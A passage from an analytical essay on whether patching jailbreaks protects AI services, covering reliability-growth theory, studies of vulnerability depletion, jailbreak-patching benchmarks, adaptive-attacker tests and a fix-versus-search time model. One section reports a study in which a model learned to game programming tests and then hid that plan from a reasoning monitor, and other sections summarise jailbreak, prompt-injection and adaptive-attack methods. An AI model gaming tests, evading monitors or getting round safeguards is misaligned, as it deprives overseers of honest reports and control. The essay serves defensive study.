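The pattern appears when a system has faults of every frequency, with roughly equal numbers in each tenfold range. In that case, there are about *K*/ε faults per unit of frequency near any frequency ε. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation, each one contributes εe^(−ε*t*) to the expected failure rate after *t* tests. Adding up all the faults gives

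∫ ε × (*K*/ε) × e^(−ε*t*) dε = *K* ∫ e^(−ε*t*) dε ≈ *K*/*t*.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the developer's testers had the code for all *t* hours and attackers do not have it, attackers succeed at a rate of only *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers also worked without the code, their *t* hours count as only *t*/λ. The attackers' success rate is then *K*/(λ × *t*/λ), which is *K*/*t* again, because hiding the code slows both sides by the same factor. Anderson concluded that, in an ideal world, attack and defence gain equally from openness.

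Paddy still beats Brian whether or not the source code is public, because he needs to find only one bug and Brian needs to find all of them. The stories also assume different kinds of fault. When faults range from common to rare, each doubling of testing halves the failure rate. In Paddy's case every bug is equally rare, so testing hardly helps until total testing time approaches a billion hours.

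Anderson spelled out the assumptions behind this result in a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, and the bugs must be independent of one another and follow the same distribution. Testers must find them at random, and engineers must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. He expected real systems to depart from all these assumptions, and attackers to look for the departures.

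Repairs were often slow. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and most attacks on networks used flaws for which a patch already existed. A developer can patch an AI model for every user at once if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it lets people download the model.

Bugs are also often related. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs were in use for about 20 years while few people outside the payment industry examined them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, which showed others where to look. Many more attacks soon followed, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Related bugs can help defenders too. For example, toolmakers found general protections against a common programming error that had caused many separate flaws.

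An adaptive misuser most directly breaks the assumption of random testing. Anderson notes that one person may test a program until it seems very reliable, and a second tester may then quickly find several bugs. Testers are much more effective when they are hostile, and evaluators paid by the vendor are often far worse at finding flaws than the people who attack the system after release. Hostile testers can also appear suddenly. After the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany, who had no legal way to watch it, put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.

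An AI developer faces a version of Anderson's question when it decides how much to publish about its safeguards. Secrecy slows misusers, but it also slows outside researchers who would have reported the weaknesses they found. The developer's own red team still has inside knowledge of the safeguards, which should give the defence some lasting advantage. Anderson thought such an advantage would be small for ordinary software, because outside testers soon do far more testing than insiders did before release.

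### Does patching use up the weaknesses?

If Paddy's story were accurate, patching would barely reduce the supply of weaknesses. Rescorla tested this on databases of reported software flaws in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). According to Anderson's summary, the number of flaws found in software of a given age declined slowly, and might not have declined at all once Rescorla allowed for possible bias in the data. Rescorla concluded that if flaws are plentiful and unrelated, publishing and fixing them might do more harm than good. Fixing one would make the software hardly any harder to attack, but announcing the fix would show attackers how to get into every computer whose owner had not installed it.

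The first half of that argument still applies to a model on the developer's own servers, but the second half is weak there because no unpatched copies remain in use.

Ozment and Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each reported flaw back to the version in which it first appeared. People reported flaws from the oldest code less often as the years passed, which suggests that the supply was running down. But it ran down slowly, with half of these old flaws surviving for at least 2.6 years. Most of the flaws reported during the study were already in the code when the study period began.

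OpenBSD's old code stayed largely the same while people removed its flaws. AI developers replace a model every few months, and the new model brings its own weaknesses, so less of the benefit of fixing the old one may carry over. Anderson expected new code to be the main influence on the reliability of ordinary software too. He suggested that reliability might settle at a level where each round of new features cancels the gains from fixing bugs.

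Besides the total supply of flaws, a defender needs to know how likely it is that the flaw he fixes is one an attacker already holds. Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the RAND Corporation, studied this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They used a private group's secret collection of more than 200 working attacks on flaws that the software's makers did not know about. On average, an attack and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years before the flaw became public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection.

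On those numbers, a defender who fixes the flaws he finds will rarely fix the one a particular attacker is using, as Brian rarely did. The true overlap was probably somewhat higher, since the data would not include a second attacker who found a flaw and kept quiet about it. People who collect attacks may also prefer the ones that others are unlikely to find. The study predates AI systems that search for software flaws by themselves. If attackers and defenders run similar systems, they may well find the same flaws more often, which would favour whoever searches first.

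None of this measures jailbreaks. People often share jailbreaks openly, so developers can learn about them too.

### Can an opponent's choice have a probability?

Terrorism analysts have argued over a related problem. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological terrorism with event trees, a method from nuclear plant safety analysis. Each branch of a tree represents something that could happen next and has a probability. Some branches were events such as an attempt failing, while others were the terrorists' own decisions, for which experts also estimated probabilities.

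In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, objected to treating terrorists' choices like the failure of a valve. It wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries, because they watch the country's defences and choose what best serves their aims. Brown and Cox went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued that even unbiased and well-calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities, because attackers will act on their own knowledge and can investigate their options before committing to one.

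Littlewood and colleagues had seen the same difficulty in computer security. The owner may know the system perfectly but not which attack will come next, while the attacker knows what she will try but not how the system will respond. The two can reasonably give different probabilities for the same breach, and the owner never sees some breaches.

Suppose a developer's reviewers can stop either fraud or harassment campaigns, but only have time to watch for one. A successful fraud does 100 units of harm and a harassment campaign does 60. Experts estimate a 70% chance that the next misuser will attempt fraud and a 30% chance that they will attempt harassment. If the reviewers watch only for fraud, the expected harm is 30% of 60, or 18 units. But if misusers notice, they all switch to harassment and the harm rises to 60 units.

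Game theory starts from the misuser's response. If the reviewers choose at random each day, watching for fraud on 62.5% of days and harassment on the rest, a misuser who attempts fraud can expect to do 100 × 37.5% = 37.5 units of harm, and one who attempts harassment can expect to do 60 × 62.5% = 37.5. Even if he knows the percentages, he gains nothing by switching, as long as he cannot tell which kind of misuse the reviewers are watching for that day. The expected harm is higher than the 18 units the experts forecast, but their forecast held only as long as nobody reacted to the defence.

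This approach assumes that the defender knows what the opponent wants and can do, and that the opponent calculates well, but the surveys Anderson and Needham cited show many opportunists. My example also treats the misuser's gain as equal to the harm, which Littlewood and colleagues warned is not generally true. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended a role for probabilistic methods but doubted that any one method would be enough.

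Ríos Insua, Ríos and Banks proposed a compromise in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). The defender assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants and believes, then uses them to work out what the opponent would probably do against each possible defence. This seems the right way to settle most of the dispute. A defender may use probabilities for an opponent's choices as long as he recalculates them whenever the defence changes, so he cannot assume that the misuse rate measured under last month's safeguards will hold under this month's.

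### Adaptation without malice

A developer cannot always tell from a person's intentions which kind of problem it has. Littlewood and colleagues distinguished how a weakness got into a system from how somebody triggers it, which gives four combinations. The examples in the table are from AI services.

| | Triggered by accident | Triggered on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental weakness** | A booking assistant misreads a date | A fraudster finds a jailbreak |
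| **Deliberate weakness** | An ordinary user sets off a back door that someone planted in the model | The person who planted the back door uses it |

Reliability theory mainly deals with weaknesses that arise by accident and that people trigger by accident. But harmless users also search for weaknesses, as the students who wanted to watch *Star Trek* did. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot which dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, gets a refusal, and rewords her question until she gets an answer. She has done what an adaptive misuser does, and if she posts her wording online, a misuser can copy it. A stricter safeguard that wrongly blocks more harmless requests therefore leads more people to look for a way around it.

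Sometimes training finds a weakness without any person searching for it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including cheating if it scores well. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, examines what happens when a developer tries to correct this. The model in the study had learned to cheat on programming tasks by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch it.

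The researchers then lowered the model's score whenever the second model flagged its reasoning. With enough training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer mentioned the plan. The penalty made open cheating score badly, but hidden cheating remained among the highest-scoring behaviours. The model arrived at it through trial and selection during training, much as a patient misuser finds a request that a patch missed.

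This failure breaks only some of the five premises of detect-and-revert. Monitoring no longer shows the fault, and the fix doesn't last. But the developer can still go back to a version from before the penalty, because that version, unlike a misuser, has learned nothing from it. The search also ends when the training run does. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid training strongly against a model's written reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misbehaviour.

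## Does a patch for one jailbreak stop its variants?

Detect-and-revert assumes that a fix keeps working even when a misuser responds by trying something else. Researchers first tested this assumption with fixed sets of attacks, and later with attackers who adapt to the defence. The two kinds of test give very different results, which also depend on how much the patch blocks.

### Instance, technique and class fixes

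Suppose the travel company catches the fraudster who got its booking assistant to write emails from a fake airline. An instance fix blocks his wording and close copies of it. A technique fix blocks the trick behind the wording, whatever the user requests with it. A class fix blocks a kind of harmful output, here any email that claims to be from an airline, however the user asked for it.

| Fix | What still gets through | Harmless requests it tends to block |
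|---|---|---|
| Instance | The same trick in new words | Very few, since hardly anyone else would write that text |
| Technique | A different trick | Requests that have the same form for innocent reasons |
| Class | Harmful output that the check fails to recognise | Honest work on the same subject, such as a real airline's emails |

Wider fixes remove more attacks for each one discovered. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "patch region" for a family of attacks that one repair can stop. In its example, *N* attacks fall into *m* regions of equal size, and the defender discovers attacks by drawing them at random. When *k* attacks remain unfixed, the next draw hits one of them with probability *k*/*N*, so finding one takes *N*/*k* draws on average. With instance fixes, finding every attack therefore takes an average of *N*(1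 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) draws. If each repair closes a whole region, the same reasoning gives an average of *m*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) draws. For 1,000 attacks in ten regions, that is about 7,500 draws with instance fixes and about 29 with region-wide fixes.

The saving depends on the regions being similar in size. Suppose nine techniques account for 999 of the 1,000 attacks, and the tenth consists of a single unusual attack. Random discovery takes 1,000 draws on average to find it, and a misuser who has that attack doesn't need any of the others.

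### Learning from a single example

Peng and colleagues, who proposed blocking new jailbreaks quickly instead of trying to withstand them all, tested how well a fix based on a few examples stops other attacks. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six published attack strategies, each with an original form and a variant that keeps the idea but changes how the attack looks. The defender sees a few successful attacks of the original form. The researchers then measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer, on new attacks of the original form and on the variant. Each set of attacks makes different harmful requests, so a defence cannot do well just by recognising a request.

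The researchers defended three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3 and Mistral. A classifier in front of each model checked what users typed. To get more out of each example, the researchers used proliferation: another AI model studied an observed jailbreak and wrote many new ones in the same style for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 for each strategy. Many of the copies were not faithful to the original, but the defences still improved.

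They compared five ways of using this material:

- an AI model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one
- the developer trains the classifier further on the generated jailbreaks
- a small statistical model sorts prompts by numerical summaries of their text
- the classifier sees the five most similar known jailbreaks before it judges a new prompt
- the system adds a written reminder of the model's principles to users' prompts.

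Training the classifier further worked best. After seeing one example of each strategy, the classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the original form and 93.6% on the variants. Text patterns also cut the success rate on the original form more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants, as expected of something close to an instance fix. Across both forms, the further-trained classifier let through 12% of attacks when it learned only from the observed examples and about 1.3% when proliferation added generated ones.

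All five methods made the systems refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot queries. The further-trained classifier added the fewest refusals, partly because the researchers reset its threshold after training to keep refusals at their earlier level. They note that it probably also helped that the classifier learned what WildChat queries look like. Harmless users whose queries look different might be refused more often.

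A 93.6% cut in the attack success rate protects less against someone who keeps trying. Suppose the patch reduced the success rate of a variant from 50% to 3.2%. If attempts were independent, a misuser would need about 31 on average to succeed, and would have a 96% chance of succeeding within 100. The patch would still be a serious obstacle if the developer banned accounts after a few flagged attempts, but a minor one otherwise.

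The benchmark also leaves out the misuser's response. Peng and colleagues fixed the variants in advance and describe them as simulating the changes that attackers may make. Nobody searched the patched system for jailbreaks it still missed. The researchers also assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after the event, so the benchmark doesn't test monitoring. The 93.6% is good evidence that a patch can work on more than the example that prompted it, but little evidence of how long the patch would last.

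### Jailbreaks that change over time

Jailbreaks in circulation change even when nobody designs them to defeat a particular patch. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. They used the votes to estimate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day.

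A detector was trained on the first month of data and never updated. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Another version was retrained every week, using its own verdicts on that week's prompts as labels. With the threshold set to block one harmless request in 1,000, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the fixed one missed about 4%. Paying people to label every prompt would not have improved on this.

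Self-training needs enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, and allowed 1% false positives, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, while the detector they never retrained caught 98.0%. A self-trained detector treats its own labels as correct, so it also learns from the wrong ones.

Piet and colleagues attribute their success to how slowly the jailbreaks changed. The website supplied only 76 distinct jailbreaks over the period, and people kept returning to the popular ones. The researchers also assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to get round it. On two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks. Weekly retraining keeps up with jailbreaks that spread and evolve in public,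 but it gives little protection against new kinds of attack. *Rapid Poison*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports that attackers can also corrupt the retraining process itself.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to use a prompt's novelty as a warning sign of a jailbreak. They worked with Transurban, an Australian toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. In a first test, Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts. It blocked 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers disguised the same prompts with each of three published methods.

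Their own guard measures how far each prompt lies from those it knows, and trains on the ones that lie far away. It recognised 95.5% of prompts from ten published types of attack as unfamiliar. It then needed a median of two single-prompt updates to reach its best performance on a type, and at most 38. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed but was modest to begin with, at about 85% out of 100% on a score that combines missed harmful prompts with false positives.

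For each type of attack, Yang and colleagues tested the guard on other harmful requests that used the disguise it had just learned. They therefore measured how quickly a guard can learn a disguise when no attacker changes it in response.

### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, developed the attacks using automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads so that it acts against its user. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

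| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | 71% on one, above 90% on the others |
| Hidden checks that attackers supposedly do not know about | 2 | 76% on one, or 95% with full knowledge of it; the other failed in every case |

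People were still better at this than the automated search. On a selected set of tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These figures are not estimates of how often misusers succeed against a real service. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took, so they assumed attackers with plenty of computing power. Their automated search against the filters could see the filter's confidence score, which a public service need not reveal. Nobody repaired the defences between attacks. The researchers also think filters remain useful because they stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, who may be a large share of those a developer faces.

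But the results for training on known attacks are directly relevant to patching. Those defences were trained on attacks generated in advance or by weak methods, and the protection did not extend to attacks designed to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where meaningful robustness has come only from training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model, and only for the types of attack it generates. Proliferation produces many examples based on the observed jailbreak, but it does not search for attacks that still work after the patch, as a misuser would. A developer could add such a search after each repair, but this would take more time and computing.

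*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports tests of two adaptive jailbreak methods against two defences, with a smaller but still large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. A guard that had held a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the 90% figures, but in both cases good results against fixed attacks were a poor predictor of results against adaptive ones.

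### When both sides take turns

Rapid repair might do better than these tests suggest, because the defender also gets to respond. *FORK* (2026) updated an AI attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each, then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. An attack counted as successful if it worked within five attempts. Averaged over all attacker versions, the success rate was 51.0% against the original guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second. Most of the improvement came from these first two updates.

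The attacker kept regaining some ground. Each newly trained version did better than the one before against the guardrail it had trained on:

| Guardrail | Previous attacker's success rate | New attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| After first update | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After second update | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| After third update | 37.5% | 39.1% |

The gains are small, since a difference of 1.6 points is about one extra success among the 65 test cases. The researchers used the same cases for training, so the figures do not predict results on new cases. They still suggest that repeated patching is worthwhile, but that its gains may level off while many attacks still succeed.

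Patching also seems to have undone some earlier progress. The attacker's second version succeeded in 31.2% of cases against the guardrail's second update. Against the third update, it was the strongest of all the attackers, so it succeeded at least 39.1% of the time. A patch aimed at newer attacks can make older ones more effective, which is a good reason for a developer to repeat old attacks after every patch, as OpenAI says it does.

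A test that stops after the defender's turn can make a patch look better than it is. In *CAITLYN* (2026), an AI system writes its own rules for detecting prompt injection. The researchers let an attacker read the rules and rewrite its attacks, with up to five tries and a yes-or-no answer each time. The attacker got 38 attacks past the rules. The researchers then gave those 38 to the system, and one update caught them all. But the update had learned from those same attacks, so the result shows a successful instance fix but not how the rules would do against the attacker's next set.

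In software, a repair can stop one attack and leave others working. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and repaired the same programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of those rounds, the change stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. In 92 of 524 intervals across all the defender's tests, at least one other attack still worked after the original had stopped working. The 117 rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. The attacker could also read the repaired code, whereas users of a chatbot on a developer's own servers see only its answers and refusals.

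The largest body of evidence on people comes from Tensor Trust, a game in which players write instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account and try to trick the models guarding other players' accounts. Each player can read every attack on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attacks recorded from June 2023 to February 2024. When a player returned within a week of a failed defence, they changed the defence in 78% of cases. Similarly worded attacks then succeeded less often against that player, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

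The repairs helped, even though amateurs made them, but the attacks kept working elsewhere. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10.0% against someone else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks in circulation that they had not received. Among the successful attacks that tricked a model into granting access directly, 23.2% were texts the attacker had received earlier. The game rewarded attacking, and most of its accounts relied on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model far weaker than today's, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings. One developer's patch does not protect other developers' models, and a public description of the jailbreak may help people attack them. Chen and colleagues suggest that defenders could describe the technique without publishing the full text, but they have not yet tested this.

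### The price of blocking more

A developer who expects variants can widen the fix, but will then also block more harmless requests. In *CAITLYN*, the update that caught the 38 attacks raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%, which the researchers call a slight increase. On a service with 10 million harmless conversations a day, it would mean wrongly blocking 200,000 of them instead of 40,000. If ten more patches each added as much, the rate would reach 18%, though nobody has shown that the increases add up this way. A developer can reset the threshold after each patch to hold false positives steady, as Peng and colleagues did, but this may let more attacks through.

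Because most users are harmless, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless conversations than real jailbreak attempts. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 on this service is a jailbreak attempt, or about 1,000 a day. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would flag about 100 of them for every real attempt. At 0.1%, it would flag about 10.

Class fixes don't need to recognise each new trick, because they depend on the result. Piet and colleagues built a monitor on this principle, which starts from conversations in which a moderation system has marked the model's answer as harmful. The monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines the jailbreak with ten known harmful requests of different kinds, and checks how many kinds of harm it unlocks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor found 95.9% of the successful jailbreaks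 in the 2023 data, and its performance did not decline over time. It also caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two machine-generated kinds, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector.

The monitor finds a jailbreak only after it has worked at least once, so the researchers intended it to alert analysts and supply examples for the detector. It also relies on the moderation system to recognise harm, and that system sometimes reacted to innocent uses of words such as "wound" or "abuse". Nasr and colleagues warn that models that judge harmfulness can be fooled like any other model.

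A developer can also build the wider fix into the model's behaviour. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained a short string of numbers that the system places before every prompt to steer the model towards a safer model's behaviour. For one version of Llama 2, the patch increased the model's size by only 0.003%. It reduced toxic and gender-biased text to levels close to the safer model's, and the text stayed about as fluent. Ordinary use can trigger most of these failures, and this kind of patch suits them well. But the researchers designed it for customers who run a model themselves, so a customer who wants harmful output can leave it out.

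How much legitimate use a class fix blocks depends on the subject. Few harmless users need detailed help with building a weapon of mass destruction, so a developer can block such answers broadly without affecting many people. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often need the same answer, so a broad block also stops much legitimate work, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

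## Who moves faster, those who find jailbreaks or those who fix them?

Even a patch that stops most variants protects a system only until a misuser finds a jailbreak that the patch misses. The amount of protection therefore depends on two times. *F*, for fixing, is the jailbreak's exposure window. *S*, for searching, is the time a misuser then needs to find another jailbreak that works.

### The share of time a system is open

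Imagine one misuser who uses each jailbreak until it stops working and then looks for the next. Each cycle lasts *F* + *S*, and the system is open to him for *F* of it. The share of time it is open is therefore

*F*/(*F* + *S*).

If a fix takes one day and the next search takes 40 days, the system is open for 1/41 of the time, or about 2.4%. If the search takes seven hours, it is open for 24/31 of the time, or about 77%. When the times vary between jailbreaks, the formula uses their averages.

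The two times also determine *N* and *W* in the yearly harm, *N* × *W* × *h*. The misuser finds *N* = 365/(*F* + *S*) jailbreaks a year, and each stays open for *W* = *F* days. That makes about nine jailbreaks and nine open days a year in the first case, and about 283 of each in the second.

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the time to a fix helps as much as doubling the time to the next jailbreak. To limit the time a system is open to 5%, a developer needs *S* to be at least 19 times *F*. That leaves about two days for each fix if a misuser needs 40 days to find the next jailbreak, and about 22 minutes if the misuser needs seven hours.

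Anthropic expected publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten, which implies that *S* is at least four to nine times *F*. If a fix took ten days, the slow end of Anthropic's range for adjusting its classifiers, new public jailbreaks could appear at most once every 50 to 100 days for that expectation to hold.

### Many searchers, saved jailbreaks and unnoticed use

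The formula assumes a single misuser. Suppose *n* equally skilled people search independently, make discoveries at a steady rate, and share whatever they find. The next jailbreak then arrives *n* times as fast, and the open share becomes *F*/(*F* + *S*/*n*). With a one-day fix and a 40-day search, ten people raise it from 2.4% to 20%, and a hundred raise it to 71%. If the hundred keep their discoveries to themselves, each has a working jailbreak only 2.4% of the time, but at any moment there is a 92% chance that at least one of them does. Private jailbreaks are less dangerous than shared ones when causing harm takes long, continuous help, but more dangerous when one answer is enough. Sharing also carries a risk for misusers, since the developer can read the same forums.

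The formula also assumes that the misuser starts searching only after losing his last jailbreak. According to The Indian Express, some people hoard new jailbreaks so that AI companies won't fix them before they can be used. For someone with a stock, *S* is zero until the stock runs out.

Suppose a misuser finds a jailbreak every 40 days and saves nine of them over a year. If each lasts one day once used, he can have nine days of access in a row instead of nine scattered ones. If each lasts ten days, he can have 90 in a row. His total access is about the same as if he had used each jailbreak when he found it, but it is uninterrupted and he chooses when it starts. This could weaken Anthropic's argument that repairs would interrupt a long weapons project.

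Saved jailbreaks can stop working, though. The developer may fix one by chance or replace the model, and a fix for a whole technique may close several at once. Saved jailbreaks probably last much less time than the secret software attacks that RAND studied, because developers replace their models often.

Jailbreaks that go unnoticed add the most to the time a system is open. Suppose the developer fixes nine jailbreaks in ten within a day and never notices the tenth, which works for 180 days until a new model closes it. The average *F* is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 180 = 18.9 days, and with a 40-day search the system is open for 32% of the time. Fixing the other nine instantly would reduce this only to 31%. This developer should spend money on detection before spending more on repair speed.

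### How long a search takes

Tests of safeguards usually report hours of work, but the formula uses elapsed time. If a jailbreak takes *E* hours of work and *n* people each work on it eight hours a day, *S* is about *E*/(8*n*) days. The same safeguard can therefore last much longer against one person than against a large group.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on AI-written examples of permitted and forbidden content, have been tested for some of the largest totals of attack hours. In the first test, in 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. The prize was for a single jailbreak that worked on all the forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the technology site BGR reported that the prototype used too much computing and refused too many harmless questions.

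A test in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. If discoveries come at a steady rate and take *E* hours on average, the chance of none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/*E*). This chance is below 5% when *E* is less than about 1,000, so the test is fair evidence that these people would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak.

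In February 2025, Anthropic opened a less restrictive version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. That is one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, although a single discovery is also consistent with an average as low as about 800 hours. The universal jailbreak took less than a week to find, so if each fix took a day, the system would be vulnerable at least 12.5% of the time.

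Anthropic published results for the successor in January 2026. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. By the same reasoning as before, this suggests that such a jailbreak takes at least about 570 hours to find on average, which doesn't show that the successor is harder to defeat than the earlier design. The clearer gains were that it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing.

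Adding up hours this way gives a beginner's hour the same weight as a specialist's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures how long its own experts need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that unlocked biological misuse in the first system, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes the progress on biological misuse to added layers of safeguards and more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

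The table shows the formula's results for these figures, assuming an eight-hour working day. The earlier example gave a higher result, 77%, because it assumed a search that runs without a break, as an automated one can.

| Work needed for a universal jailbreak | People searching | *S* | Open if a fix takes 1 day | Open if a fix takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.02 days | 98% | 99.8% |
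| 7 hours | 1 | 0.9 days | 53% | 92% |
| 1,000 hours | 1 | 125 days | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,700 hours | 1 | 463 days | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 3,700 hours | 100 | 4.6 days | 18% | 68% |

The seven-hour and 3,700-hour rows describe different systems and different people, so they don't contradict each other. It is uncertain which is closer to the time a real misuser would need. AISI's testers were specialists, and a misuser may also lose accounts during the search, which red-team hours may not reflect. On the other hand, many people would probably like to defeat a popular chatbot.

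Biology is also one of the best-defended subjects. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that finding a jailbreak for one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. If each search takes ten minutes, the developer would have to fix each jailbreak within 32 seconds to keep the system vulnerable no more than 5% of the time. Some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, cover only particular subjects, and AISI found that a few malicious requests got answers without any jailbreak.

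Testers in 2026 also got past chatbots' safeguards quickly, though their tests measured something less demanding than a universal jailbreak. In May, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, and that no model resisted fully. These results show that a misuser can get some forbidden material quickly, but they are weaker evidence about whether he can get reliable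 help for as long as he needs it.

AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's safety document, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, and the model seemed to lose none of its skill. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones AISI reported. If it did so between rounds, each round was a search against a newly repaired system, and *S* for expert attackers was still sometimes only hours.

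### How long a fix takes

To close a jailbreak, a developer has to notice it, repair the system, and check that the repair works. Published repair times usually start when the developer learns of the problem, so they leave out the first part of *F*, which may be the longest.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, can shorten that part. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. A bounty may also persuade people to report jailbreaks they have been keeping secret, as long as it pays more than they expect to gain from keeping them. But a programme that rewards only universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report a narrower one, which may be all a fraudster needs.

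According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the later steps are to reproduce a reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. This process and the round-the-clock programme for Astra make a short *F* plausible, but outsiders can't quantify it until a developer publishes the times from first use to verified repair. Anthropic's figure of one to ten days for adjusting its classifiers is more specific, but it is the company's own estimate and concerns weapons of mass destruction, where it has most reason to hurry.

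Outside that field, some weaknesses have stayed open much longer. In spring 2026, researchers at the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a loophole that let people use Claude to attack computer networks. The Indian Express reported that it was still open weeks later and that closing it could also stop companies from testing their own defences. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". For requests that both attackers and defenders make, *F* may depend less on engineering speed than on whether the developer wants to close the weakness.

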